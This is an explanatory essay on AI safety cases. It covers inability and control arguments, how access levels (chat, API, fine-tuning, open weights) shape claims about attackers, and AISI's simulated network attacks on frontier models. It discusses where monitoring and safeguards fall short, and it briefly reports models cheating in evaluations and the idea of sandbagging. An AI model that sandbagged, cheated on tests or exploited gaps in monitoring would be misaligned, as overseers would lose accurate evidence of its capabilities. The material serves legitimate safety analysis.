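# How claims that people with an AI model cannot cause serious harm depend on access and deployment

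## What it means to claim that a person with a model still cannot cause harm

Before releasing an AI model, a developer may argue that it is safe because even a person using it could not do serious harm. For example, the developer might claim that a novice using the model cannot find and exploit a flaw in a power company's network. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could argue for a very similar claim in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The claim about the novice depends on more than the model, and nobody could check it as worded because it doesn't specify who the novice is, which version of the model they have, how long they get, or who is watching them while they work.

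Goemans and colleagues distinguish a non-technical novice, such as a disgruntled worker with no coding or security background, from a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst or engineer. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on the attack. A model that doesn't help the worker might still help the analyst a lot.

The version of the model matters because the public one usually refuses to help with an attack and often has filters around it. Developers can also run an unsafeguarded version, which answers all requests (papers call it "helpful-only" or "pre-mitigation"). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guardrails on a released model can hide its full capabilities. A novice who gets nowhere with the public version may have been stopped by its refusals, even if the model was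 capable of helping.

The claim involves two periods of time. The attacker has a few weeks, and the developer also wants the claim to hold for some period after release, during which other people will find better prompts and write better software around the model. Who can watch the attacker depends on where the model runs. A developer that runs it on its own servers can usually inspect the requests and close the account, but nobody is monitoring a person who has downloaded the model. A developer could therefore be right that an analyst with one afternoon in a filtered chat window cannot cause harm, and badly wrong about the same analyst with a month and a private copy.

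### Safety cases and their parts

The natural place to settle these details is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to industries such as energy and transport, where a run of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough to make a system safe. The paper includes who can access the model, and how, as part of the setting. So a safety case for an AI model is incomplete until it describes the deployment context: who gets the model, in what form, with which safeguards and monitoring, and for how long.

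*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for departing from established practice. AI developers tend to write the case after building the model, to justify deploying it, while engineers in older industries use the case to think about hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism seems especially relevant to claims about what people can do with a model, since access often changes after launch. If a developer opens a fine-tuning service six months later, the argument it wrote for a chat product no longer describes the access users have.

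Goemans and colleagues build their safety case from claims, evidence, assumptions and defeaters. A claim is a statement about the world, such as the one about the novice, and the developer breaks broad claims into narrower ones until evidence can support them directly. Evidence might be test results or an outside review. An assumption is a statement that must be true for the evidence to support the claim, for example that the hacking exercises in the test resemble the work of breaking into a real power company. A defeater is a stated reason why the claim might fail despite its evidence. One of their defeaters is that monitoring may not catch harm from copies of an openly released model in time.

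That defeater concerns access. An access assumption is a statement about access or deployment that must stay true for a safety claim to hold, and safety engineers have notations for recording such assumptions. In a sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected violations of the usage policy to staff. If the developer switches off the assistant, it needs to re-examine the case, even though the model hasn't changed.

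### Teams, uplift and elicitation

A human-AI team is a person or group, here usually an attacker, working with a model towards a goal. How such a team divides its work can change within hours. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on 41 people with access to an AI assistant at a live hacking contest, where players solve security puzzles for points. As the contest went on, teams handed the assistant larger and larger pieces of the work. The players were not criminals, but the finding suggests that a short test of people new to a model could understate what they would do with it after some practice.

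A model-alone claim concerns what a model can do by itself, with stated tools and computing budget. It rests on fewer assumptions about access because it leaves out what a person might add or change, but it still depends partly on deployment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) covers an argument by Google DeepMind that its models cannot scheme, meaning covertly pursue their own goals. The reviewers objected that it was unclear what the system under test included and what form it might take in deployment, where it could have tools and a store of accumulated context.

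Uplift is how much using a model improves a person's chance or speed of success compared with working without it. Researchers use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND has used it for any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute applied it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has occasionally used it for the change from one model version to the next, rather than a change in human performance.

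Whether a model counts as giving an attacker uplift can depend on how uplift is defined. Goemans and colleagues count it only when the model raises an attacker to the level of a higher tier. The tier above the technical non-expert is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. By that definition, a model that halves the analyst's working time without making them as good as an apprentice gives no uplift. A developer could truthfully report none, even though a power company might face twice as many attempts. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a framework that also covers larger and more frequent attacks.

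*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes improvement, when AI access may also make no difference or make people worse. It asks each study to name its population, AI system and comparison group, and warns that results may not carry over to other model versions or kinds of access. It also warns that a trial with 30 people in each group would detect a moderate effect less than one time in five. A small trial that finds no significant difference between people with and without the model is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot help.

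Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full capability through prompting, tools or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Goemans and colleagues argue that the amount needed depends on how sophisticated the attacker is. Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker. For a sophisticated one, evaluators should use the best current methods, including fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), and stop only when further rounds bring little improvement.

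### Inability and control

The claim about the novice can rest on either of two different arguments, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. An inability argument is that AI systems cannot cause unacceptable outcomes "in any realistic setting", including on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, or after the developer has published the model and removed every restriction. A control argument is only that they cannot do so "given existing control measures", such as output filters and monitoring. *Safety Cases* compares the first to an infant who cannot walk, and so will not steal a diamond however badly its owner guards it, and the second to a capable thief who will not steal it as long as he is kept in jail.

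To make an inability argument, a developer first has a red team (people who play the attacker) work out what users or AI systems could try if nothing restricted the model. The red team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for tasks too dangerous to test directly, such as building a weapon. The model has to fail these proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations. The developer must also show that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that the model will keep failing throughout deployment, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers would be.

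A control argument follows much the same steps, but with the safeguards in place and the red team looking for ways around them. It holds only if the developer keeps the model's weights secure. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the safeguards.

In the power company example, a claim that the model lacks the skill to help should still hold if someone downloads the model. But if the developer means that filters would block the novice or that staff would ban the account, the claim holds only while those filters and staff are in place. A developer who tests only the public chat product, sees novices fail, and reports an inability is in fact making a control argument.

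An inability argument is supposed to hold whatever access people have to the model, but in practice it can end up depending on access. The argument has to cover the future, and models can gain abilities after release as people train them further or build better scaffolding. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers keep testing after deployment and withdraw a model that becomes dangerous, but they note that both remedies need secure weights. Developers can avoid this dependence by leaving a wide margin of safety. The model should fail even much easier versions of the dangerous tasks, so that a few years of further training and better scaffolding would probably not enable it to do the dangerous ones.

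Margins like that get harder to show as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability and later on control, and there are signs that this shift has begun. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. When a company cannot rule out such help, its case for safety depends at least partly on its safeguards, and therefore on who can get around them.

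### Four levels of access

An access level is what a user can do with a model. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access levels, from models that no outsider can use to models with public weights, code and training data. The four levels that matter most for claims about attackers are a chat product, an API, a fine-tuning service and downloaded weights.

The user of a chat product can change only what they put into the conversation. The developer runs everything else. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host of a model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards at a high rate. But a developer who finds a weakness can fix it for every user at once.

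An API (application programming interface) lets the user's own software send requests to the model. The user still cannot alter the model, but can build software around it. Goemans and colleagues note that someone with technical skills could turn the model into an agent that is more capable than the same person typing into a chat window, so they want evaluators to test that arrangement separately. The developer can still block or withdraw access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), an early account of release levels, lists the ability to track users and their activity for risky behaviour among the advantages of API access. But the provider sees only the traffic to and from the model, not the rest of the user's program.

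How much API traffic a developer keeps also varies by customer. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, but some customers can apply to have their content excluded. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI tells eligible customers that it does not retain their prompts or responses after processing and that its staff cannot review them. It also acknowledges that some serious risks may become apparent only across several interactions, while its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. In August 2026 it previewed a system meant to address this. An attack on a power company would probably take many requests, most of which would look unremarkable on their own. A developer's safety case therefore needs more detail than a statement that it monitors the API.

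A fine-tuning service gives users more control over a model. The provider trains a version of the model on examples the user supplies, which can change how it behaves, possibly including whether it refuses requests. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) describes such services as friendly to beginners, because the provider supplies the computing power and the code. OpenAI then charged $0.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) of training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The novice's $1,000 would have bought 125 million tokens, so cost was not much of a barrier. The provider can still screen the training data, and because it hosts the altered model, it can monitor how people use it or shut it down. At this level of access, a developer needs test results from a fine-tuned model to claim inability, and good reason to trust its data screening to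 claim control.

Once users can download a model's weights, the developer loses control over how they use it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes what the holder of a copy can do without the developer's cooperation or knowledge: retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it so that it needs less computing power, put it inside an agent with tools, and pass the result on. Open weights have benefits, including independent research and private use on one's own machines, but the developer cannot recall them or make anyone install a fix. Websites that host models can take a copy down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but a determined person can find another copy. Novices may still lack the hardware to run a large model, though compression and rented computers make this less of an obstacle.

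Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for a model with public weights may need more foresight about future risks, since nobody can effectively take the model offline. Their allowance for lighter elicitation is also hard to defend for such a model. It makes sense when an unsophisticated attacker has to improve the model alone, but with public weights, a skilled stranger can improve it once and post the result for novices to download.

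## The model alone and the person with the model: a simulated network attack

A claim about what a model can do by itself should be easier to support than a claim about what everyone who might use it can do. Writing both claims about the same test result shows how much easier. A suitable test is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) ran on a series of models during 2026.

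### How the test works and which models have passed it

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. The attack starts with exploring the network and ends with taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody defends the network, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

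Each attempt has a limit of 100 million tokens, which covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, explain that the model learns whether it has completed the whole attack but gets no signal of partial progress. Evaluators score it by how many of the 32 steps it reached. No person helps along the way. A full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, costs roughly $85 according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

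Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model announced that April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development finished in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, although Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had given AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10.

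With only ten attempts, the gap between three successes and six could easily be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

By the summer, finishing The Last Ones was no longer rare. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished once in ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, had already finished, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks, and in December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had finished the hardest, Zero Energy. That network has stronger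 security and, unlike The Last Ones, no route to the end planted by its designers.

### Two claims about Claude Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, but its failure to finish The Last Ones makes it a good example. A developer could be tempted to claim from that failure either that Opus 4.6 does not finish the simulated attack unaided or that no attacker using Opus 4.6 could finish it.

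As worded, the claim about attackers is false. If a human expert can complete the attack in about 20 hours, an expert with access to Opus 4.6 can complete it without using the model. The developer has to restrict the claim to people who could not finish without the model, and specify who those people are. It could choose the technical non-expert from Goemans and colleagues, a data analyst or engineer with $1,000 and several weeks. The claim "No technical non-expert could finish using Opus 4.6" could be tested, but much more has to hold for it to be true than for the claim about the model alone.

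| What the claim depends on | Opus 4.6 does not finish unaided | No technical non-expert using Opus 4.6 could finish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The version AISI tested | That version, and any altered version the person can get |
| Tools | The tools AISI supplied | Any tools the person can find, buy or build |
| Budget | 100 million tokens per attempt | Whatever $1,000 buys, over as many attempts as the person likes |
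| Test conditions | The network as built, with a foothold and no defenders | The same |
| Skill | Not involved | The person cannot supply what the model lacks, even after practice |
| Time | Only the length of a run | Several weeks is too short to find a way through |
| Access level | Only what AISI needed to run the test | Neither chat nor API access, nor any fine-tuning on offer, is enough |
| Being stopped | Not involved | If the claim relies on it, the developer notices and acts in time |

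AISI's runs support the claim about the model well, but they don't quite prove it. If Opus 4.6 succeeded one time in ten, there would still be about a 35% chance that all ten attempts would fail. That success rate is plausible, because Kimi K3 finished once despite getting only to step 17 on average, barely further than Opus 4.6.

A success rate that low would matter much more for the claim about people, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. At $85 each, the analyst's $1,000 would pay for eleven full attempts. If each had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 69%. However, The Last Ones has no defenders, and on a real network ten failed attempts would give defenders plenty of chances to notice the attack.

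Besides restarting the model, the analyst can help it during a run. An average of 16 steps doesn't show how much help the model would have needed to go further. AISI points out that a run could stall because the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it failed to sustain a long plan. Someone with no hacking skill might fix the planning problem by keeping notes and telling the model to give up on a dead end. A missing skill is harder to supply, but sometimes a person would have to supply it only once. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, where a competent IT worker could perhaps have helped it continue. The published scores for Opus 4.6 don't show how often the analyst would need to help it.

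How the analyst reaches the model matters too. In a chat window, they would have to copy commands and results back and forth by hand to carry out an attack that takes an expert 20 hours. Through an API, they could give Opus 4.6 much the same tools that AISI did. They couldn't retrain it on their own computer, because Anthropic keeps the weights private. AISI's test could not have established that limit, since it depends on Anthropic's security and release policy.

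If a model completes the simulated attack unaided, anyone who can run it under the same conditions can get the same result by starting it and waiting. But a model's failure doesn't show that people using it would also fail, because a single hint from them may be enough to finish the attack.

### Misuse and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) draws a related contrast in describing how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It distinguishes misuse, where the adversary is a user who deliberately instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI itself, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.

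A developer can learn a lot about misalignment by examining the model, since the question is what the model will try to do. Assessing misuse also requires examining the deployment context, because how dangerous a model is depends on who can use it and what they want. Shah and colleagues propose assessing misuse by asking which kinds of attackers might be involved and what they would do with the model's capabilities. Their defences against misuse mostly aim to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would abuse them.

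The contrast is useful but has exceptions in both directions. DeepMind's second line of defence against misalignment is monitoring and access control, which are features of the deployment. Shah and colleagues also allow a developer to argue that misuse is implausible because the model failed tests of dangerous capabilities, which is evidence about the model. They warn that it would be naive to conclude that outsiders cannot cause harm just because the developer's own testers could not, since a real attacker may try much harder. When they test safeguards, they compensate by giving their red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. AISI's runs of The Last Ones include no such human effort, because they test the model alone.

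A model that takes over a network by itself because a criminal told it to is a case of misuse, so "the model alone" does not mean the same thing as misalignment. AISI explicitly directed its models to attack, so the scores measure what the models can do, whoever gives the order, and provide little evidence about whether a model would attack without one.

### If inability is strict, why should access matter?

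One might object that the claim about attackers looks fragile only because it is a bad inability claim. Inability in the strict sense that Clymer and colleagues use already assumes unrestricted access, and if people can't cause serious harm with unrestricted access to a model, they can't with less. So a developer that has shown inability in this sense doesn't need to know who has which kind of account.

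Suppose evaluators gave analysts a copy of Opus 4.6 fine-tuned for hacking, the best available tools, plenty of time and no monitoring, and the analysts still made no progress. It would be very surprising if similar analysts did better using a filtered chat interface.

But developers can usually make only narrower claims than that. Experts can finish The Last Ones without a model, so a claim based on it has to be limited to less skilled people. The developer then has to assume that those people won't become more capable. Someone could sell the analyst a ready-made program that steers the model through the difficult parts, which would make the analyst a more capable attacker without teaching them anything.

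Access can also be narrower in a test than anyone intended. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models they tested, to measure the most the models could do. That removes one restriction, but it is not the same as letting an attacker retrain the model. The agencies could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and they first published their assessment a few days before the planned release of its weights. Moonshot later released the weights, TechInformed reported, so other people could run the model on their own machines. A score from the hosted version is a poor basis for a claim about what someone could do with a retrained copy.

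A claim about a named model may apply to only one version of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited-release programme for the model, received the stronger version, while some of the published benchmark results came from the early one. A reader of those results could have judged the early version fairly without learning how capable the participants' version was.

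Access is irrelevant to a claim that people with a model cannot cause serious harm only if the claim isn't limited to particular people, versions or services. Once a developer tests particular people using a particular version through a particular service, the claim depends on real attackers not having more skill, a more capable version or less restricted access.

### Model-alone results have conditions too

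Claims about the model alone also depend on assumptions, including how many tokens the model is allowed to use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could complete The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set a limit of 10 million, which would have been generous for many published tests, would have reported that Mythos Preview could not finish it.

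In the same research, AISI estimated how long a shorter hacking task can be, measured in an expert's working time, for a model to complete it four times out of five. For the best models, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increases from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones was still rising at 100 million tokens, so that score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

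Other choices also affect the results. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques that work on any model, so better software might get more out of the same weights. They also chose to tell the model whether it had succeeded, which a different evaluator might not do. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 AISI said it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so even when a model finishes a run, evaluators need to check how it did so.

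The claim about Opus 4.6 therefore has to state the test conditions, which is possible because the evaluator chose them. Another laboratory with the same weights, tools, budget and network could repeat the test, and nothing that happens after release will change the fact that this version did not finish under those conditions. The claim about the analyst, however, can become false next month even if the model stays the same, because the price of tokens might fall, someone might publish better software, or the developer might open a fine-tuning service.

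The claim about the model doesn't cover a fine-tuned copy of Opus 4.6, which has different weights and needs its own test. But the claim about people covers every copy they could make or obtain, including copies that don't exist yet.

The token budget also means something different in the two claims. In the claim about the model, 100 million tokens is a test setting, while in the claim about people it represents money they would have to spend. McFadyen and colleagues write that evaluators can learn what well-resourced actors could achieve from results at high budgets, and about misuse by people with fewer resources from results at low budgets. The cost of a given budget depends heavily on the model. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that gets less far than Opus 4.6, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. At $1.19 each, the analyst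 could afford more than 800 attempts.

The claim about the model is easier to defend mainly because it is narrower. A developer that goes from "did not finish with 100 million tokens" to "cannot carry out an attack like this" is making a prediction about other budgets, other tools and later versions, and needs separate evidence for it, even if the model acts alone.

### An attacker can simply start the agent

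The distinction between the model and the person could also seem outdated. If a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, a person only has to tell it to begin, so the attacker has the same capabilities as the model alone.

Zero Energy is the best evidence for this view. The two OpenAI models that AISI tested on it had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the most sensitive part of a company's network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models received only the objective, and they worked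 out new attack techniques and built their own tools to reach it. An analyst who could start such a run would need almost no hacking skill once inside the network.

The user's skill therefore matters much less with a model this capable. The analyst still needs a version that will carry out the attack, and AISI had switched the safeguards off. They also need "initial access", which in computer security means a first foothold in the target's network, not access to the model. AISI lists both among the barriers that remain for real attackers, along with the need to avoid or outpace the people watching the network. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router gave the models an even better starting position than AISI had intended, and there was no security team to respond.

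Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees.

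How dangerous a capability is depends partly on who has access to the model. OpenAI runs the Astra models on servers it controls, so the danger depends heavily on whether its safeguards hold and whether it notices an attack in progress. Kimi K3 is much less capable, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the agencies' tests. Moonshot can do little about misuse now that the weights are public, whereas the developer of a closed model that also finished The Last Ones one time in ten could still step in. Keeping models closed may not protect anyone for long from what the Astra models can do. Haigh expects open models with comparable hacking abilities during 2027, since AISI's findings suggest that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months.

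A developer that assesses only what a model can do alone can also miss the danger of a person using it. OpenAI places a model at its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Both conditions describe a model that works by itself. A model that needed an expert's help at one point in each attack might meet neither, yet a criminal group with one expert could use it against hundreds of companies.

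AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. It said that a person steering the models might improve the results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it as describing its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

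## A template for arguing that a model cannot help cyber attackers

A developer that releases a model because it did badly on dangerous tasks is making an inability argument, even if nobody writes the argument down. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a template for writing down such an argument about cyberattacks. AISI's summary of the work, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, says that doing so makes it easier to see where people disagree and how the argument might fail for later models. The template is an early description of the method and concerns a hypothetical model. Goemans and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

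### From the top claim to a test score

The argument starts from the claim that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues label this claim C1.1, using C for claims, E for evidence and D for defeaters. They say a real safety case should specify whether the release is staged or global, and whether people get API access or an open model. The template leaves these details blank, so a developer using it has to fill them in.

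The claim then splits into one about conventional attacks, which use techniques that people already understand, and one about novel attacks, which use methods that nobody knows yet. For conventional attacks, the developer claims that the model would not uplift attackers "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards" (C2.1). Goemans and colleagues define a realistic setting by the prompts, the practical enhancements such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, and resources such as computing budget and internet access. This claim also depends on deployment, because the kind of release affects which enhancements are realistic.

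Developers can't test every possible attack, so they choose combinations of attacker, method and target. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest ones, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In their worked example (C3.1), the model cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water systems. The attacker is the analyst with $1,000, and uplift again means performing as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. The definition of this attacker also assumes access to "commercial AI models and basic AI-enabled tools", but doesn't mention a model that a more skilled person has altered and passed on.

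The template's proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player must find a "flag", usually a random string hidden in the target system. One set tests finding flaws (C4.1), for example by identifying the file that contains a weakness and then the faulty code. The other tests exploiting them (C4.2). A program can score both by checking whether the player has found the string.

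The developer then needs a threshold. To set it, researchers would ideally give the same puzzles to technical non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search. Suppose the non-experts solve 4 of 40 puzzles and the apprentices solve 12. If the score in the test with the model is 10, the developer can still report no uplift, even though that is more than double the non-experts' score without it.

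The branch ends in the claim that the model did not score higher than the apprentice baseline in testing (C7.1), which a second review of the results supports (E7.1). A developer can check this claim almost completely, but C3.1 doesn't follow unless the puzzles resemble the work of attacking real infrastructure and the threshold is set at the right level. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose puzzles that the model is bad at (D5.1), and that combined scores may not capture everything a model could do in the real world (D5.2). They also note that the choice of attacks could miss something important, since governments keep some methods secret (D3.1).

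### Three ways to run the tests

In a fully automated test, the model works without human help, as it did in AISI's runs of The Last Ones.

An automated test with human oversight adds a person who can give the model hints, write extra prompts or adjust the scaffolding. Evaluators can vary the amount of help to find the least help the model needs to succeed. C7.1 assumes this setting. It is closer to a human-AI team than an unaided run is, but the person helping is an evaluator, not the analyst. An expert evaluator might give better hints than the analyst could, which would make the model's failure stronger evidence. But the analyst has several weeks to find a solution, probably much longer than an evaluator would spend on one puzzle.

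In a human uplift trial, people attempt the tasks with the model's help through a chat interface, and researchers compare their results with those of people without the model. This is the most direct test of the claim about attackers, but it is expensive and needs volunteers whose skills and determination are similar to those of the attackers they represent. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines a similar question about education: whether AI help lets a novice with no experience of penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses) approach the results of people who attempted a national cybersecurity challenge. A good answer would help set a threshold, though someone learning to hack for a competition may not behave like someone planning a crime. Goemans and colleagues concede that the lack of reliable data on human uplift makes an inability case less credible.

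Choosing a test setting also means choosing which kind of access to test. A trial in which people use a chat window provides little evidence about an analyst who connects the model to hacking tools through an API, so a developer that sells both kinds of access needs more than one test. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to justify their choice of settings with expert input (E6.1). None of the three settings automatically covers a person who retrains the model, so developers have to account for retraining through elicitation.

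### Matching the effort to the attacker

Goemans and colleagues call elicitation inadequate when it falls short of what the relevant attacker could foreseeably manage. They match the effort to the attacker because C3.1 concerns what one kind of attacker could get out of the model. An analyst with $1,000 is unlikely to assemble a private database of software flaws and train a model on it, so a test that did so would be better evidence of what a government could achieve. If the claim were about a government, the same test would be necessary and might still be too weak, because the government could have better data than the evaluators (D8.2).

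Attackers can borrow other people's improvements to closed models as well as open ones, which weakens this reasoning in both cases. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best scaffolding from outside developers increased the average success rate on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, by almost 40% compared with the best models in minimal scaffolding. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to follow public leaderboards for new enhancements (E8.2), but acknowledge that some people will keep their improvements secret (D8.1). Their main remedy is to set thresholds conservatively, so that a modest improvement after release does not make the model dangerous.

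Goemans and colleagues also consider sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. They suggest fine-tuning the model on successful examples to reveal any ability it is hiding (E8.3), but think sandbagging is less relevant to misuse than ordinary lack of effort.

The worked example no longer fits leading models, with or without better elicitation. AISI still sorts its cyber tasks by the same tiers, from technical non-expert to expert. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the average success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 GPT-5.5 reached 99% on tasks for practitioners, the tier above apprentice, and 71.4% on tasks for experts. These rates measure success on tasks graded by difficulty, whereas the template compares the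 model's scores with people's, so the two measures aren't identical. Still, it is hard to imagine apprentices solving 99% of practitioner tasks, so a developer could not honestly make claim C7.1 about GPT-5.5.

AISI anticipated this when it introduced the template. It said confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more. Developers of more capable models would also have to argue that their safeguards prevent misuse. The template remains useful for weaker models and for showing what a developer loses when it can no longer claim inability.

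### Attacks that nobody has seen

The other half of the case is the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks (C2.2). Evaluators can't write a puzzle about a method that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer to monitor the model, its downstream use and the wider threat landscape after release, with help from governments and specialist firms (E2.1). If something new turns up, the developer revises the safety case to check whether the claim still holds (E2.2). If it doesn't, the developer follows an emergency protocol to take the model offline (E2.3).

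The template gives two defeaters here. The first is that new kinds of attack could do harm faster than monitoring can catch them, and that monitoring may miss downstream use of open models until it's too late (D2.1). The second is that developers have strong reasons not to shut down a product that earns them money (D2.2).

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, turn this half of the template into a timetable. Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five more days, and the model goes offline within one more, for a total of at most seven days. The case also needs a limit on the harm possible in that time. Barrett and colleagues suppose that no new kind of attack in the past caused more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of its detection, and infer that an AI-enabled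 one would not either.

All these details are illustrative, and Barrett and colleagues don't claim that the argument is strong. The inference about losses looks especially doubtful because past attacks were limited by human speed. It also seems hard to reconcile with C2.2, the claim that the model poses *no* risk, because the timetable is compatible with a billion dollars in losses, which few people would consider no risk.

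They then ask how confident a developer could be that the whole timetable would work. Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that monitoring is fast enough, 90% that the revision is, and 80% that the withdrawal is. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43.

The argument also rests on four assumptions, including that no delays occur between the steps and that an emergency drill resembles a real emergency. Including all four lowers the figure to about 0.2. To be 95% confident in the timetable, the developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each of the seven parts, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the same staff may handle all three steps and so the parts are probably not independent. But Barrett and colleagues doubt that a developer could reach 99.3% on any of the parts.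 Attackers try to avoid detection, and they sometimes exploit software flaws for long periods before anyone notices.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate the probability that each defeater is a valid objection by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play different experts. The estimates were 71% for D2.1 and 67% for D2.2. These figures deserve little weight. Repeating the exercise ten times gave similar answers, but copies of one small model can all give the same wrong answer. The questions also didn't specify a release, and D2.1 is much more serious for some releases than others.

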